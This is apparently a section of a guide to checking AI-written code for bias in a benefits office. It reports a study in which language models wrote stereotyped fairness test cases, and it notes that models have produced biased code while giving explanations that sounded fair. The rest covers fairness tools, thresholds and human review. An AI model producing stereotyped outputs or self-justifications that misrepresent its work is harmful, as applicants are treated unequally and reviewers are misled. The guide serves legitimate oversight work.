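An experiment by Du and colleagues gives a reason not to rely on fairness tests written by the assistant itself. They showed 11 models a function that rates a person on something like leadership or the likelihood of an illness, using only yes-or-no attributes that aren't protected. They then asked for test cases with a positive result, listing gender and race among the values to fill in. Since the function used neither, the models' choices of gender and race revealed their own associations. The researchers used 72 prompts and collected 25 responses to each.

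The test cases often followed stereotypes. The models tended to make leaders and rational people male, and sympathetic and gentle people female. For patients with HIV, all the models mostly chose men, and most chose Black people. GPT-4o left gender out of 44% of its HIV responses. In the rest, its preference entropy was only 0.03, so nearly all the patients had the same gender.

Tests need to cover every group that the code may affect. Most people with HIV in the United States are men, so a male patient is a realistic test case, but a set with almost no women can't show how the code treats women. Qwen2.5-7B gave "Asian" as the race on every topic, which fits no single stereotype but would leave every other racial group untested.

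Nine of the 11 models had a lower FairScore, the combined measure described earlier, for test cases than for functions. GPT-4o scored 0.86 for functions and 0.75 for test cases, and Llama2-13B scored 0.84 and 0.48. The other two models, Mistral-7B and CodeGemma-7B, scored higher for test cases, although the paper describes the pattern as consistent across all the models. The two tasks covered different subjects, so the scores don't prove that writing tests causes more bias than writing functions.

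In another version, the models received a person's gender and filled in the other attributes. They often gave men and women different values, especially for traits that people associate with women. This is a particular problem for counterfactual tests, because if a model writes a "matched" man and woman from scratch, the two may differ in more than gender, and the tester won't know which difference changed the result.

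Telling the models to be fair and avoid biased code was unreliable here too. With that instruction, Llama2-7B's score for traits associated with women rose from 0.66 to 1.00, but Llama3-8B's fell from 0.61 to 0.49.

The experiment used older models and didn't measure whether stereotyped test cases miss real faults. Its results are still a reason for caution, so people at the benefits office should decide which groups, limits and correct answers the tests cover. An ordinary script can then generate every combination and make each matched pair by copying a record and changing one field. The model can help write that script, since a programmer can check that its output includes every expected combination.

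### Fairness tools

Free software can handle the group comparisons. In Fairlearn, a Python package that began at Microsoft Research, a tool called `MetricFrame` calculates any chosen measure for each group:

```python
from fairlearn.metrics import MetricFrame, count, selection_rate

results = MetricFrame(
    metrics={"approved": selection_rate, "people": count},
    y_true=correct_decisions,
    y_pred=program_decisions,
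    sensitive_features=people[["sex", "age_band"]],
)
print(results.by_group)
```

The output has a row for each combination of sex and age band. Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* strongly recommends including the number of records in each group. Its example splits 18 invented records into six groups of two to six. The share of positive cases that the model finds ranges from 0% to 100% between groups, but such differences mean little with so few records. Bootstrapping, which Fairlearn's *v0.10.0* release notes list as a new feature, estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the same records.

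Fairlearn can also compare groups within bands of another variable. For example, the office could compare men and women with similar incomes, since income should affect the decision. The documentation advises caution, because past discrimination may have influenced income. Comparing only households with the same paperwork would likewise hide the tax-return problem.

AI Fairness 360 is a similar package from IBM with a wider range of methods. Its first release included nine algorithms for reducing bias, according to IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360*. AI Fairness 360's *Getting Started* says the package's measurements work after a basic installation, but some algorithms need extra software.

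| Tool | Latest release as of June 2026 | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | June 2026 | Measuring and reducing unfairness |
| AI Fairness 360 | April 2024 | Measuring and reducing unfairness |
| Aequitas | February 2026 | Audits and reports |
| TensorFlow Model Analysis | June 2026 | Comparing and monitoring groups in TensorFlow systems |
| What-If Tool | October 2021 | Exploring individual cases and groups |

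The dates come from Fairlearn's own comparison. An old release may still calculate rates correctly, but the office should check that it works with current versions of Python before relying on it.

These packages analyse decisions after a program has made them. The office still needs its own scripts to send prompts, run the generated code safely and build counterfactual pairs. The algorithms for reducing bias can help with trained models, but they are of little use for the heating-grant function, because a programmer can simply delete the marital-status rule.

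### When protected data are unavailable

The office may not hold data on ethnicity or religion, or may be unable to use it lawfully. It can still do code inspection, counterfactual tests and tests with blank fields in full, because they all work on invented people. But it can't check whether neutral rules have unequal effects.

The deployer can ask a sample of applicants to give the information voluntarily, telling them its purpose and keeping their answers from the staff who decide claims. People who distrust the office may be less likely to answer, so the sample can miss those most at risk. Another option is to compare areas, for instance by checking whether approvals are lower in districts where census figures show higher numbers of recent immigrants. A difference between districts can point to a problem, but it may have other causes.

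Estimating ethnicity from names and addresses usually makes gaps look smaller. Suppose two groups are the same size, the program approves 60% of one and 40% of the other, and the estimate puts 20% of each group's members in the wrong one. If these errors have nothing to do with approval, the measured rates are

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%

The real gap is 20 points but the measured gap is only 12, so the office would need nearly three times as many people to detect it. If the errors are related to approval, the measured gap could instead be larger than the real one. Any reported result should therefore include the error rate.

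When none of these is possible, the office can ask who would find each neutral requirement hard to meet. Caseworkers could probably have identified the people without tax returns before anyone collected data. This method depends on what caseworkers know, so the office should state in writing that it didn't measure the effect.

### Decide what can go live

Research doesn't supply a release limit, and a limit that suits one decision may be far too loose for another. The office should set its limits before it sees the results, when nobody yet has a reason to move them. For the heating grant, it might choose these:

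- A function goes live only if it gives the correct answer for every test record and uses no protected attribute without an approved reason.
- For each high-risk question, the upper limit on the rate of biased queries must be no more than 1%.
- Among qualifying households, approval rates must not differ by more than five percentage points between the main groups.

The office can be strict about functions, because programmers can correct a fault before anyone uses the code. It can't inspect every query in advance, so it has to accept some risk or stop the assistant from answering certain questions.

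A limit on the gap between two groups' approval rates should apply to the gap's whole confidence interval. Suppose a function approves 95% of 400 qualifying households in one group and 93% of 400 in another. The gap is two points, but its 95% interval reaches 5.3 points, so the office hasn't shown that the gap is within the limit. With 800 households in each group and the same rates, the interval would reach 4.3 points and the function would pass.

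Someone who didn't write the prompt should review the code and test results and have the authority to block release. The model's explanation of its code is a poor substitute for this review, since models have written biased code after reasoning that sounded fair. The reviewer should also decide whether a measured gap between groups is justified, because no statistical test can determine that.

The office keeps the prompt, system prompt, model version, settings, code, test records and results, along with the reviewer's name and reasons. With these, another person can repeat the test and, if a claimant later complains, find out which version of the code produced the decision.

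### Retest and monitor

A released function doesn't change when the office switches to a new model. It needs new tests when someone edits it, when the grant's rules change or when different people start to apply. If many refugees moved to the city, for example, a rule about tax returns could harm far more households than it did when the office tested it.

The office should fully retest the system that writes caseworkers' queries after any change to the model, system prompt, tools or database. It should also rerun a few prompts every week, because a hosted model may change without notice. These short runs can reveal only large changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the bias rate from 1% to 3%, the office would need about 770 queries from each version.

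For code generated on demand, some checks have to run before the caseworker sees an answer. The assistant can hold any query that uses a protected attribute outside the approved list and send it to a reviewer. It can count households before and after each join and warn the caseworker if some disappear. It can also run the query on the artificial database, with protected attributes swapped, before running it on real records. None of these checks would reliably catch a query that uses a proxy for a protected attribute, and no published study appears to have measured how many biased queries they would stop.

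A reviewer should therefore also read a random sample of queries that passed. If 2% of queries have a fault the reviewer can recognise, a weekly sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% have it, the chance is about 10%, and the office would wait ten weeks on average to see one. Complaints and appeals may reveal such rare faults sooner.

The office should also compare outcomes between groups over time. Fairlearn advises teams to check whether the data have changed within vulnerable groups, whether the actual harms match the expected ones and whether users have changed their behaviour. Caseworkers might learn, for instance, that a certain wording produces shorter lists and start using it for every household.

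The office can also reduce the amount of new code it has to monitor. If caseworkers ask the same question every week, a programmer can review, test and save one query that answers it. The assistant then only needs to recognise the question and run the saved query.
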